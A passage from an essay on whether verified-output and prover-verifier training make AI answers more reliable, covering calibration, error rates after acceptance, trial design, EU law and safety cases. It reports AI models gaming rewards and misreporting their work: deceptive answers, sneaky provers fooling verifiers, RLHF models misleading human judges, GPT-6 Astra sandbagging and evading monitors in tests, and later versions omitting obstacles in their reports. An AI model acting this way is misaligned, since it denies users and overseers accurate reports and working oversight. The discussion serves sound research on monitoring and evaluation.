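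Researchers have since varied what the model has to report. *RL-ARC* (2026) has it state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) bases the reward on entropy, a measure of how widely the possible answers are spread, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about several possible answers instead of settling on one. The entropy experiments again used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, so they can't show how commercial models behave.

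### How often commercial models guess

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) no longer describes the best models, but it shows what a company can change between generations. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, which the models answered without web access. The table gives percentages of all questions, and the last column is again the remainder.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
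| o3 | 54 | 46 | 0 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |

The small GPT-5 model gave slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini and about a third as many wrong ones. It also gave fewer wrong answers than the full GPT-5 model, which gave far more right ones. But when the small model did answer, it was wrong 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the full model. The ranking of the two GPT-5 models therefore depends on which measure is used, and none of these measures captures calibration.

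OpenAI also trained GPT-5 on tasks it couldn't complete, such as questions about a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't. On a test with missing images, GPT-5 gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, compared with 87% for o3. The gain was much smaller on AbstentionBench, a broader set of underspecified and unanswerable questions, where GPT-5 recognised 53% of the cases in which it should have declined and o3 recognised 44%. The missing-image test closely resembles one of the training situations, so the contrast suggests that the honesty learned in training carried over only partly to other questions.

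A 2026 result is consistent with this. According to the website Live in the Future, Artificial Analysis found that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57% of the questions on its AA-Omniscience knowledge test correctly, a record at the time, but had a hallucination rate of nearly 90%. That rate is presumably a share of the 43% of questions the model didn't get right, since it can't be a share of all questions. If so, GPT-5.5 answered a little under 39% of all questions wrongly and declined only about 5%. The report is second-hand and doesn't cover calibration. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-5.5 twice since then, and GPT-6 Astra may decline more often.

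### Whether search and stronger models make this unnecessary

A model that can look up a birthday doesn't need to guess it. Supporters of this view can point out that GPT-5 thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on open-ended questions. They can also argue that companies can keep improving models' knowledge and search without specifically rewarding them for declining to answer. If errors become rare enough, users may not care how a model handles the few questions it can't answer.

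The GPT-5 comparison is weaker support than it looks. OpenAI had specifically trained GPT-5 to hallucinate less, so greater ability may not explain the improvement. Search doesn't explain it either, because the improvement was more than fivefold both with and without web browsing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that GPT-5 still hallucinates, though significantly less.

The TruthRL experiment shows the separate effects of adding documents and changing the reward. Under the right-or-wrong reward, adding documents cut the Llama model's wrong answers from 63.3% to 47.7%. Changing the reward without adding documents cut them to 20.5%. Documents did more to increase right answers, which rose from 36.7% to 52.2%. Search therefore reduced the number of questions the model couldn't answer, while the reward determined whether it guessed or declined on the rest. Kalai and colleagues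 argue on theoretical grounds that when a search fails to settle a question, guessing still earns more than declining under a right-or-wrong reward.

A frontier model with good search will fail less often than an 8-billion-parameter one, so the gap between the two remedies is probably smaller for the best products. But GPT-5.5 seems to have reached record accuracy while still answering almost every question, which is hard to explain if models learn to decline simply by becoming more capable.

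### What the verifier has to score

To support trust as well as accuracy, a verifier has to score "I don't know" below a right answer and above a wrong one. Similarly, DeepSeekMath-V2 can receive a reward of up to 0.24 for a failed proof if it accurately describes the proof's faults. The penalty for errors should reflect how much they harm the user, so a model that pays invoices needs a larger penalty than one that looks for old files. Training and tests should also mix answerable and unanswerable questions from the same field, because otherwise a model can score well by declining every question that looks unfamiliar.

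In longer work, the verifier would have to score each statement separately. A medical note may contain forty correct statements and one doubtful one. Declining to write the note wouldn't help, so the model should get credit for marking the doubtful statement. Sometimes the best response is a question, such as asking the office whether its dispute is about the price or a scratched desk. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that three categories can't capture hedging, leaving out details or asking for clarification. Judging those responses requires open-ended scoring, which models exploit most easily.

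Training a model to state its confidence also requires a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers, because the model learns to predict the verifier's verdict, which may differ from the truth. The verifier in the pension example ended up accepting nearly every answer, although most were wrong. If a developer used it to score confidence, the model would get the most reward by claiming near-certainty every time. Before telling users what "90% sure" means, the developer has to compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy on independently checked answers.

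## Whether answers can be made checkable without losing accuracy, and at what cost

Training a model to write checkable answers may leave it less accurate than training it only to be correct. In OpenAI's 2024 experiments, prover-verifier training brought the prover to about 60% accuracy on school mathematics, while training for correct answers alone brought it to about 80%. That loss matters even to a buyer who mainly wants to catch mistakes. Suppose a clerk quickly reads 1,000 answers from each model and misses 40% of the wrong ones when the text is hard to follow and 20% when it is clear, in line with the roughly twofold difference in errors that OpenAI reported. The clerk would miss about 80 wrong answers from either model, but the model trained to be checkable would give about 200 fewer correct answers.

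| Model | Right answers | Wrong answers | Wrong answers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate but hard to check | 800 | 200 | 80 |
| Less accurate but clear | 600 | 400 | 80 |
| Accurate and clear | 800 | 200 | 40 |

Clear writing halves the share of errors that the clerk misses, but the clearer model makes twice as many errors. The number that get through is therefore still 80, and the office has 200 fewer right answers. The miss rates are invented, and other rates would give a different result, but a loss of accuracy this large can cancel the benefit of easier checking. Kim and Lee are trying to achieve the result in the last row of the table.

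### Solving first and explaining afterwards

In February 2026 Kim and Lee proposed dividing the work between two models. The solver trains as usual, for correct answers only, and then stays fixed. A translator reads the problem and the solver's reasoning, and rewrites that reasoning as a solution that a small verifier can check. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2024, partly because they worried that training the reasoning could encourage a model to hide its intentions.

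Unlike the 2024 definition of completeness, Kim and Lee's doesn't require the answers to be right, so accuracy is the solver's business alone. The translator has to meet a new requirement, faithfulness. Write s(x) for the solver's solution to problem x, τ for the translator and v for the verifier:

- Faithfulness: τ(s(x)) ends with the same answer as s(x).
- Completeness: if correct(x, τ(s(x))) = 1, then v(x, τ(s(x))) = 1.
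- Soundness: for every possible solution z, if correct(x, z) = 0, then v(x, z) = 0.

This notion of soundness is stricter than the 2024 version because it covers every possible text, not only those from the prover's own family of models.

Training again alternates between the two sides. The translator also has a sneaky role, where it sees the right answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one, and the verifier learns from both kinds of translation. After eight rounds, Kim and Lee tested the system on 1,024 problems. The solver alone got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%, a difference of one problem. Their version of the original method got 22.3% right.

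Preserving accuracy was easier than making the answers checkable, because the translator's instructions include the solver's final answer and tell it to end with that answer. A model that reliably copies that number will keep the solver's accuracy, regardless of the text above it. So the result shows that translation need not reduce accuracy, but it can't show whether checking becomes easier. Kim and Lee's only evidence that it does is their own reading of samples, in which the translations became shorter and more structured.

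One of their samples gives some reason for doubt. In the problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver must find the total, which is 168. The faithful translation from round 8 states the 42, calculates 3 × 42 = 126, and then gives 168 as the answer without showing the addition. Before training, the translator had included that step. The sneaky translation from round 8 takes the same two steps but gives 126 as the answer. A reader can tell which is right only by going back to the question and finishing the sum. This is one easy problem, but it shows that a shorter solution can be harder to check, and that training with a verifier can remove a step a person would want to see.

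The comparison with 22.3% is also biased in the translator's favor, because the translator starts from working that the solver had room to write out, while the rival prover had to write its proof without thinking first. The models were also small and old, and current models have mastered problems like these. A translator for a frontier model would have to rewrite long solutions to hard problems, and it might not be able to follow them.

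### When the solver is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and a faithful translator has to keep those wrong answers. The theory rewards the translator for a more convincing text even when the answer is wrong. Kim and Lee acknowledge in their proof that both roles are trying to trick the verifier in these cases. This does no harm at an exact equilibrium, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer, but a real verifier accepts some.

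The reward used in practice is different. For each of the solver's solutions, the translator writes four versions, and the verifier's scores are rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the reward for a version that keeps the solver's answer. A version that changes the answer always gets −2.

| Solver's answer | Verifier's rescaled score | Translator's reward |
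|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1 |
| Right | −1 | −2 |
| Wrong | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Wrong | −1 | −2 |

When the solver is wrong, the translator earns the most for a text that is only slightly more convincing than average. A text that made the mistake obvious would score below average and get a flat penalty of −2. Even the most persuasive text gets a better reward than that, because none of four scores can be more than about 1.7 standard deviations above their average. The reward therefore discourages the translator from exposing the solver's errors, which a clerk needs to see. Kim and Lee didn't try it, but a developer could remove the flat penalty in these cases, so that the translator gained by writing an unconvincing text whenever it suspected a mistake.

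They also don't report how often the final verifier accepted translations of wrong answers. A buyer would need that false acceptance rate more than the 56.9%, because a translator that tidies up muddled, wrong working could leave the buyer worse off.

### How weak the checker should be

A developer also has to choose the verifier's size. Kirchner and colleagues tried several sizes, measuring each by the verifier's computing power relative to the prover's.

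| Verifier's relative compute | Result |
|---|---|
| One ten-thousandth | Training was unstable and gave weak provers with poor legibility |
| One thousandth to about one sixtieth | Training worked in much the same way throughout this range |
| Equal to the prover | The prover was accurate but hard to read, and the verifier stopped becoming more robust |

The researchers suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, and that an equal-sized one is so similar to the prover that the sneaky prover can predict its mistakes. But they tuned the mixture of training solutions only for a verifier a thousandth of the prover's size, and can't rule out that other sizes would have worked with better settings. The evidence on human readers when verifier and prover are equal in size also comes from their flawed pilot study.

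Among the verifier sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. After the initial round, no sneaky prover could fool a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute, at least within 8,000 training steps. So a developer would probably choose the largest verifier that still keeps the text readable.

Choosing the verifier's size becomes harder as provers grow. Suppose a company trains a new prover with ten times the compute and keeps its old verifier because it reads about as well as a hurried person. The verifier's compute then falls from a thousandth of the prover's to a ten-thousandth, the ratio at which training was unstable in the 2024 experiments. If the company enlarges the verifier too, training may stay stable, but over several generations the verifier will become a better reader than any customer, and text that satisfies it may be too difficult for people. The 2024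 experiments varied only the verifier, so they can't show whether the ratio or the verifier's own ability matters more.

A translator might help, because its size doesn't have to match the solver's. The company could pair a very large solver with a medium-sized translator and a small verifier. The translator would then have to follow a much stronger model's reasoning, which is the problem the company was trying to solve for its customers. Kim and Lee briefly tried a smaller verifier, with half a billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion, and saw only limited improvement in legibility.

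### What a developer would have to pay for

Both methods need a known answer to every training problem. A company that already uses RLVR for mathematics and code has these answers, so it would pay little extra there. For medical notes or customer disputes, it would have to pay experts to produce them, and experts' answers can contain many errors, as Fox and colleagues found when they audited clinicians' notes. Kirchner and colleagues hope that later methods will need fewer known answers by using other signals, such as whether several solutions agree. That would be cheaper, but several solutions can share a mistake.

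Repeated training also adds compute, because the models start afresh each round. In some of the 2024 experiments, a round took 8,000 steps, the same as the comparison run that trained only for correct answers, so five such rounds would take five times as many steps. Kim and Lee trained their solver for eight passes through its data and their translator for up to eight passes in each of eight rounds, ending a round early once the sneaky translations were convincing enough. These figures come from a late stage of training on small sets of problems, so they can't be scaled up to estimate a commercial budget.

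The verifier should need fairly little compute. Developers commonly increase a model's size and its training data together. If the verifier follows that pattern and is trained with a thousandth of the prover's compute, it would have roughly a thirtieth of the parameters and need about a thirtieth as much compute per word. Most of the added compute goes to training the prover or translator repeatedly.

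Neither paper gives a figure for the resources its checking requires, but OpenAI has published one for a different kind of check. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The system looks for data theft and unauthorised access, not errors such as wrong invoice totals, so a prover-verifier check could need much more or much less compute. The figure shows that a large laboratory will use substantial extra compute for checking when it considers the risk serious enough.

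Another drawback is that both methods train the same model to write honest solutions and subtly false ones. Kirchner and colleagues noticed that the helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky one. They also trained some sneaky provers separately to test the verifiers, so a developer could keep the two apart and sell only the helpful one, but would then have to train a second large model and keep it secure.

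Some laboratories may not want to train a sneaky prover, because it earns its reward by fooling a check. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines for reinforcement learning advise against rewarding reward hacks. A laboratory would train the sneaky prover in order to repair the check, but it would still need to show that the habit of fooling checks stays in the model it intends to discard.

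The last cost is human evaluation. At 45 seconds each, the judgements in the main 2024 study took at most about 200 hours, a small expense for a company training frontier models. Evaluating harder work would cost more, because a pension memo, for example, needs a specialist and far more than 45 seconds.

Training the model on people's approval instead might save this money, but it can also lead people to accept more wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After standard RLHF training, the models were no better at the tasks, but the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The size of the effect may differ for current models, but the study gives a good reason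 to measure how many errors people catch, against known answers, instead of asking how clear or persuasive they find the text. Nobody seems to have tested Kim and Lee's translations this way.

### Products that hide their reasoning

Many commercial products already divide their output much as Kim and Lee do, into a hidden or summarised chain of thought and a separate answer for the user. A developer could reward the chain of thought only for leading to correct answers and train the visible answer to be checkable. This would add little to the cost of running the product, because the model has to write an answer anyway.

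The user would then be checking an explanation that the model wrote after reaching its answer. Kim and Lee instruct the translator to use the solver's reasoning, but they reward it only for giving the same final answer. This hardly matters for an invoice, since correct working proves the total however the model found it. It matters more if an office asks which supplier to drop, because the model's real reasons might be irrelevant or biased, and the explanation could leave them out.

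Developers can look for such problems in the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but doesn't write it down. Legibility is a separate property, because a model can give a clear proof without revealing its intentions in its reasoning.

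On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial". Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to reveal incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

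These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide what it was doing, so they concern what it can conceal and are not evidence that it conceals mistakes in everyday work. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and says that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol.

The trend will probably continue. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they control what they write. Better pretraining and some design changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they grow. RLVR is a form of reinforcement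 learning, so verified-output training may contribute to the problem. A solver that writes down less of its reasoning would also give a translator less to work from.

According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts feared that Astra's reported design, a looped transformer, would spread beyond OpenAI and eventually lead to models whose reasoning people can't read at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. Such a standard would help people oversee a model's reasoning, but a model could meet it and still give customers answers that are wrong or that they can't check.

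When a grader reads a model's chain of thought, training can reward the model for hiding its reasoning. Developers can at least avoid this by keeping the chain of thought from automated graders. The Indian Express reports that this is one of the early guidelines for frontier training runs in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

The original prover-verifier method conflicts with that guideline if the text it trains is the model's chain of thought, because the verifier reads all of that text. Kim and Lee's system is compatible with the guideline because the solver's reward depends only on its final answer and the verifier reads only the translation.

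Keeping a model's reasoning hidden from the reward function is harder than it sounds. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time.

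Even without such an error, training the visible answer could affect the hidden reasoning if the same model writes both, because both depend on the weights being trained. Kim and Lee avoid this by training a separate translator and leaving the solver fixed. A company that wanted the same protection would have to maintain two models and run both for every answer it wanted people to check.

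## What evidence would justify making it standard practice

Training a model to give checkable answers takes computing power and expert time, and sometimes makes the model less accurate. It is worthwhile if it keeps enough wrong answers out of people's finished work, but researchers have seldom measured whether it does. How much evidence they would need depends on what "standard" means.

A laboratory that adopts the method for its own training needs the least evidence, because it pays for a failed run itself and can go back to the earlier model. It mainly needs to know that the trained model beats one given the same computing power for other training, when both are scored by experts or by a verifier not used in training. Laboratories have seen enough evidence in mathematics and code to use the method routinely. The ThinkingBox results come close to meeting this standard for office work, but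 the model was trained and scored with the same kind of verdict.

A company that advertises its product as verified needs more evidence, because its customers bear the risk. They need to know how many of the answers the product passes are wrong, how many answers it holds back, and which cases the company tested. They can learn little of this from the name of the training method.

A legal requirement to use the method would need the most evidence, because it would exclude suppliers who reach the same accuracy in another way. Its supporters would have to show that the method itself causes the improvement in several occupations and that no cheaper method works as well.

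### How many accepted answers are wrong

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. A verifier accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it accepts 855 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Of these 865 answers, 1.2% are wrong, compared with 10% before the check. The verifier also rejects 45 right answers and 90 wrong ones, and somebody has to review all 135.

This error rate after acceptance is the figure that a user needs, and it depends on the model as well as the verifier:

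| Right answers out of 1,000 | Share of wrong answers accepted | Right and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Error rate after acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 10% | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 900 | 50% | 855 | 50 | 5.5% |
| 500 | 10% | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 475 | 250 | 34.5% |
| 960 | 50% | 912 | 20 | 2.1% |

The pattern is easier to see as a ratio of wrong answers to right ones:

wrong accepted / right accepted = (wrong / right) × (f / c)

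Checking answers with a verifier divides the ratio of wrong to right answers by c/f, where c is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. When c is 95% and f is 10%, the ratio is divided by 9.5. If the model is usually right, the accepted answers are then very reliable, but if it is right only half the time, almost one accepted answer in ten is still wrong. When f rises to 50%, the ratio is divided by only 1.9.

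In the last row, training has raised the number of correct answers from 900 to 960, but an accepted answer is nearly twice as likely to be wrong. This is because more of the remaining errors are of a kind the verifier misses, which raises the false acceptance rate from 10% to 50%. At that rate, the model would have to get about 978 answers right to leave users no worse off than before. The 50% is invented, but Scale AI's runs against a weak verifier show that training can shift errors toward those the verifier misses. A company can reduce the problem by keeping one verifier out of training and using it only to check customers' answers, as long as the two verifiers don't share the same blind spots.

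A seller should also publish the share of answers its verifier accepts. A verifier that accepted only the easiest 100 of 1,000 invoices might have a perfect record, but the clerk would still have to handle the other 900.

### How many cases a claim needs

A test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of finding no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Finding no errors in n cases therefore supports, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 3/n. With no errors in 300 invoices, a seller can claim a rate below 1%. Claiming fewer than one error in 1,000 takes about 3,000 invoices with no errors.

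One error in the test raises the 3,000 to about 4,700, and two raise it to about 6,300. In the first row of the table, 10 of 865 accepted answers were wrong, an observed error rate of 1.2%. At the same confidence, however, a seller could claim only that the true rate is below about 2%.

Only accepted answers that an expert has examined count as test cases. With the verifier in the first row, the model would have to answer about 3,470 questions to produce 3,000 accepted answers. If an expert spent ten minutes on each accepted answer, the test would take 500 hours for one kind of task. The maker of a widely sold bookkeeping product could afford this, but a small firm with a specialised product might struggle.

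Making test cases independent is harder than collecting many of them. Suppose the 3,000 invoices come from 30 suppliers, each with its own template. A model that misreads a template will probably get all of that supplier's invoices wrong, so the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent cases. That would only support a claim that the error rate is below 10%.

A company selling a model can also choose which test to report. A model with an error rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a 3,000-case test. If the company tests ten such versions on fresh cases, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass and can be advertised. The company could also keep adding cases and stop when the results look good. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that an ordinary fixed-size test loses its guarantee when people may stop at any time, while statistical tools called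 e-processes keep it. The simplest protection is for the company to register the version, the number of cases and the pass mark with an outsider before testing starts.

### When the work changes after the test

Even a large, honest test is evidence only about work similar to the work it includes. The same paper cites a method by Geifman and El-Yaniv for systems that answer some questions and abstain on the rest. With high probability, their method limits the error rate on the answered questions, but only when new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases.

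The invoices an office handles change over time. The office may take on a foreign supplier, or a clerk who has seen a month of correct totals may start sending the assistant disputed bills that weren't in the test. If the model is right on only half of the new cases, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 1.2% to 9.5%, even though neither the model nor the verifier has changed. A formal check can avoid this, but few office tasks have one.

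A model's test results may also fail to hold for its next version. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra in telling users what it had and hadn't done. His *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the system card for the next release, which reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. An office that relied on an assistant's reports would need to know about such changes before it upgraded, and it couldn't learn of them from the old version's test results.

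So a seller has to keep testing. If experts checked 300 randomly chosen accepted answers each month and found no errors, that would support an error rate below 1% for that month's mix of work. The sample would be too small to support a claim of one error in 1,000, but it would quickly reveal a jump to 9.5%.

### A trial that could decide the matter

None of this shows that verified-output training is the reason a product is reliable. Researchers need a controlled trial to show that, and nobody seems to have run one with people doing ordinary work.

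The trial would start with one base model and train copies of it in three ways, with equal computing power:

- Ordinary training on expert examples and human preferences.
- Verified-output training with RLVR or rubric rewards.
- Prover-verifier training, perhaps with a separate translator like Kim and Lee's.

A fair comparison requires equal human effort as well as equal computing power. Somebody has to write the answer keys and rubrics for the second and third methods, so experts should spend the same number of hours on examples for the first. The researchers should also repeat each kind of training at least three times, because Yang and colleagues found that an apparent gain can disappear when the training is repeated.

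The copies would do work from four occupations that differ in how much a program can check. In bookkeeping, a program can check most totals, and in customer support it can inspect the final records. Clinical notes are harder to check because they can leave things out, and there may be no good check for contract advice. The cases should come from real offices and clinics and date from after training ended, so that no copy could have seen them.

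People who do these jobs would then receive the answers, without being told which copy wrote them, and decide whether to use, recheck or discard each one. They should work at their normal pace, and the answers should contain errors at the model's real error rate, unlike the balanced mix of correct and incorrect answers in OpenAI's 2024 study.

The trial needs these users because even a good answer can lead people to misjudge when to rely on the model. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, in which a language model's explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincingly wrong answers. Experts who scored only the model's text could have missed this effect.

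For a random half of the cases, users would also see the verdict of a verifier that no copy had trained against. This would separate the benefit of training from the benefit of checking answers during use. If the ordinary copy did as well as the others once users could see a verdict, a hospital should buy the check and let the developer train the model however it likes. The researchers could also test a cheaper remedy called "cognitive forcing", which means designing a system so that people have to think about a question before they accept its advice. Buçinca and colleagues, whose work the paper also cites, found that it reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations alone did.

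Experts who don't know where the work came from would score the model's answers and the users' finished work. They should also score some work that people did without AI, because the maintainers in METR's study rejected many human fixes too.

The researchers should publish in advance which results would count against the method. The table suggests some.

| Outcome | Result that would count against adoption |
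|---|---|
| Serious errors in finished work (the main outcome) | No fewer than with the ordinary copy |
| Error rate after acceptance | Higher, even if the model is more accurate overall |
| Right answers that users redo or throw away | Enough of them to cancel the time saved |
| Scores from experts and unused verifiers | No gain, although the training verifier's scores rose |
| Time per finished case, including rechecking | Longer, with no fall in serious errors |

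To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in serious errors from 5% to 3%, the trial would need about 1,500 cases for each kind of training in each occupation. That is 18,000 cases in total, or 3,000 hours of marking at ten minutes per case. The trial would need more cases if each user handled many of them, because one person's mistakes tend to be similar. The marking would be a modest expense for a company that trains frontier models, but recruiting enough doctors and lawyers might take a long time.

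A clear fall in serious errors in all four occupations would be a good argument for a general requirement. If errors fell only in bookkeeping and customer support, the method could become standard there, but the result would not support requiring it for clinical notes. If all three kinds of training did equally well, laboratories might still choose verified rewards because they are convenient, but legislators would have no reason to require them.

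Outsiders would need deep access to run or audit such a trial, and some now have it for another purpose. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November 2026 with the independent assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they can see unfinished versions of models, source code, and training and test data. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. The first assessments concern alignment and safeguards rather than errors in work such as invoices, but they show that a laboratory can give outsiders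 the access that a training trial would require.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act already requires "high-risk" systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life. Providers must declare that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The article doesn't set a figure, and leaves it to the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

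A separate rule, the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires providers to test a high-risk system before release against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. They may test it in real-world conditions. A provider could comply by promising an error rate after acceptance below 1% and testing enough cases to support the promise. It could also choose a much less useful metric, such as accuracy on an old set of exam questions, but the European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the technical documentation to explain why the metrics are appropriate.

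The same list includes the training techniques, what the developer designed the system to optimise for, and signed and dated test reports. A company that trained its model on rubric rewards would therefore have to document that it did so. None of the three texts requires verified rewards or any other training method.

These duties don't apply yet. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices. The dates moved partly because the technical standards were late, but the new dates are fixed even if the standards still aren't ready. A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The National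 Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the Act's core requirements as unchanged.

These duties would not cover many of the products discussed so far. An assistant that totals furniture invoices isn't among the listed uses, and a medical scribe would probably come under the 2028 date only if it counted as a medical device. Buyers of ordinary office software will have to ask for error rates in their contracts.

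The Commission announced on 19 October 2026 that it had published the reference to EN 18286:2026, the first technical standard written for the Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Because the standard is harmonised, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with a particular part of the law. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) specifies that this part is Article 17, on quality management. A company that follows the standard may therefore still have to show separately that its system's accuracy is appropriate.

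The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, is voluntary. It recommends measuring performance under conditions similar to actual use and leaves the choice of training method to the developer. Lehane (2026), writing on behalf of OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, calls for mandatory national regulation that is "capability-based", so that a company's duties would depend on what its model can do.

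### Safety cases

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a more demanding form of evidence, the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. Besides reporting test results, the developer has to explain why they support the claim and what could make them misleading.

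OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants. By 18 November, OpenAI had reported that it had introduced safety cases.

OpenAI's guidelines also cover how people should review these arguments. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* reports that a team member who didn't write the safety case looks for holes in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the safety case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument holds. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate it, the company has to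 be ready to pause the affected training.

The guidelines are about preventing dangerous behaviour during training, and The Indian Express notes that they don't cover deployment. But a seller could use the same format, a safety case with a written dissent, for accuracy. The seller might cite 300 cases with no errors to support a claim that fewer than one in 100 accepted totals are wrong on English-language invoices from British suppliers. The writer of the dissent could then point out that all 300 came from four suppliers. The case and dissent together would be more useful to a buyer than a percentage alone, and because a safety case applies to a given context, nobody could reuse it for clinical notes.

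OpenAI has since moved further towards common measures. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, with a first threshold based on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. Perplexity may help people compare models' capabilities, but it doesn't measure how often an accepted answer is wrong. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes OpenAI as hoping that standards will create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions are closer to what a buyer of office software needs.

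### Whether a standard should name the training method

A committee could write verified-output training into a standard by name, but the technique would probably change before the standard took effect. A European standard takes about six years on average, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). Lambert and his co-authors named RLVR in late 2024, so a standard begun then would appear around the end of 2030. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average to four years, which is still a long time in this field, and letting companies rely on some intermediate results before a standard is finished. The European Parliament and the Council have yet to consider the proposal.

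A standard that names a training method can be too restrictive, as the history of prover-verifier training shows. A standard based on the 2024 version would have made suppliers accept a large loss of accuracy. Less than two years later, Kim and Lee's translator seemed to avoid that loss, at least on school mathematics, but a supplier bound by the standard couldn't have switched to it. Naming the method can also be too permissive. Scale AI's runs against a weak verifier would have met the standard, just like its runs against a strong one.

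Who writes the standard also matters, because companies that already use a technique would gain from a rule that required it. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a November request for more openness in how standards bodies draft the rules for the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form their own standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could probably revise its rules faster than a European committee, but the three companies would be writing rules for themselves.

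Supporters of method-based rules can reply that tests of results have serious gaps. Supporting a claim of fewer than one error in a million would take three million cases without an error, and nobody is going to examine that many. A supplier that had to provide a formal proof with each answer might reach that error rate without such a test. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra. If a model is more careful when tested, its measured error rate will be lower than its error rate in normal use.

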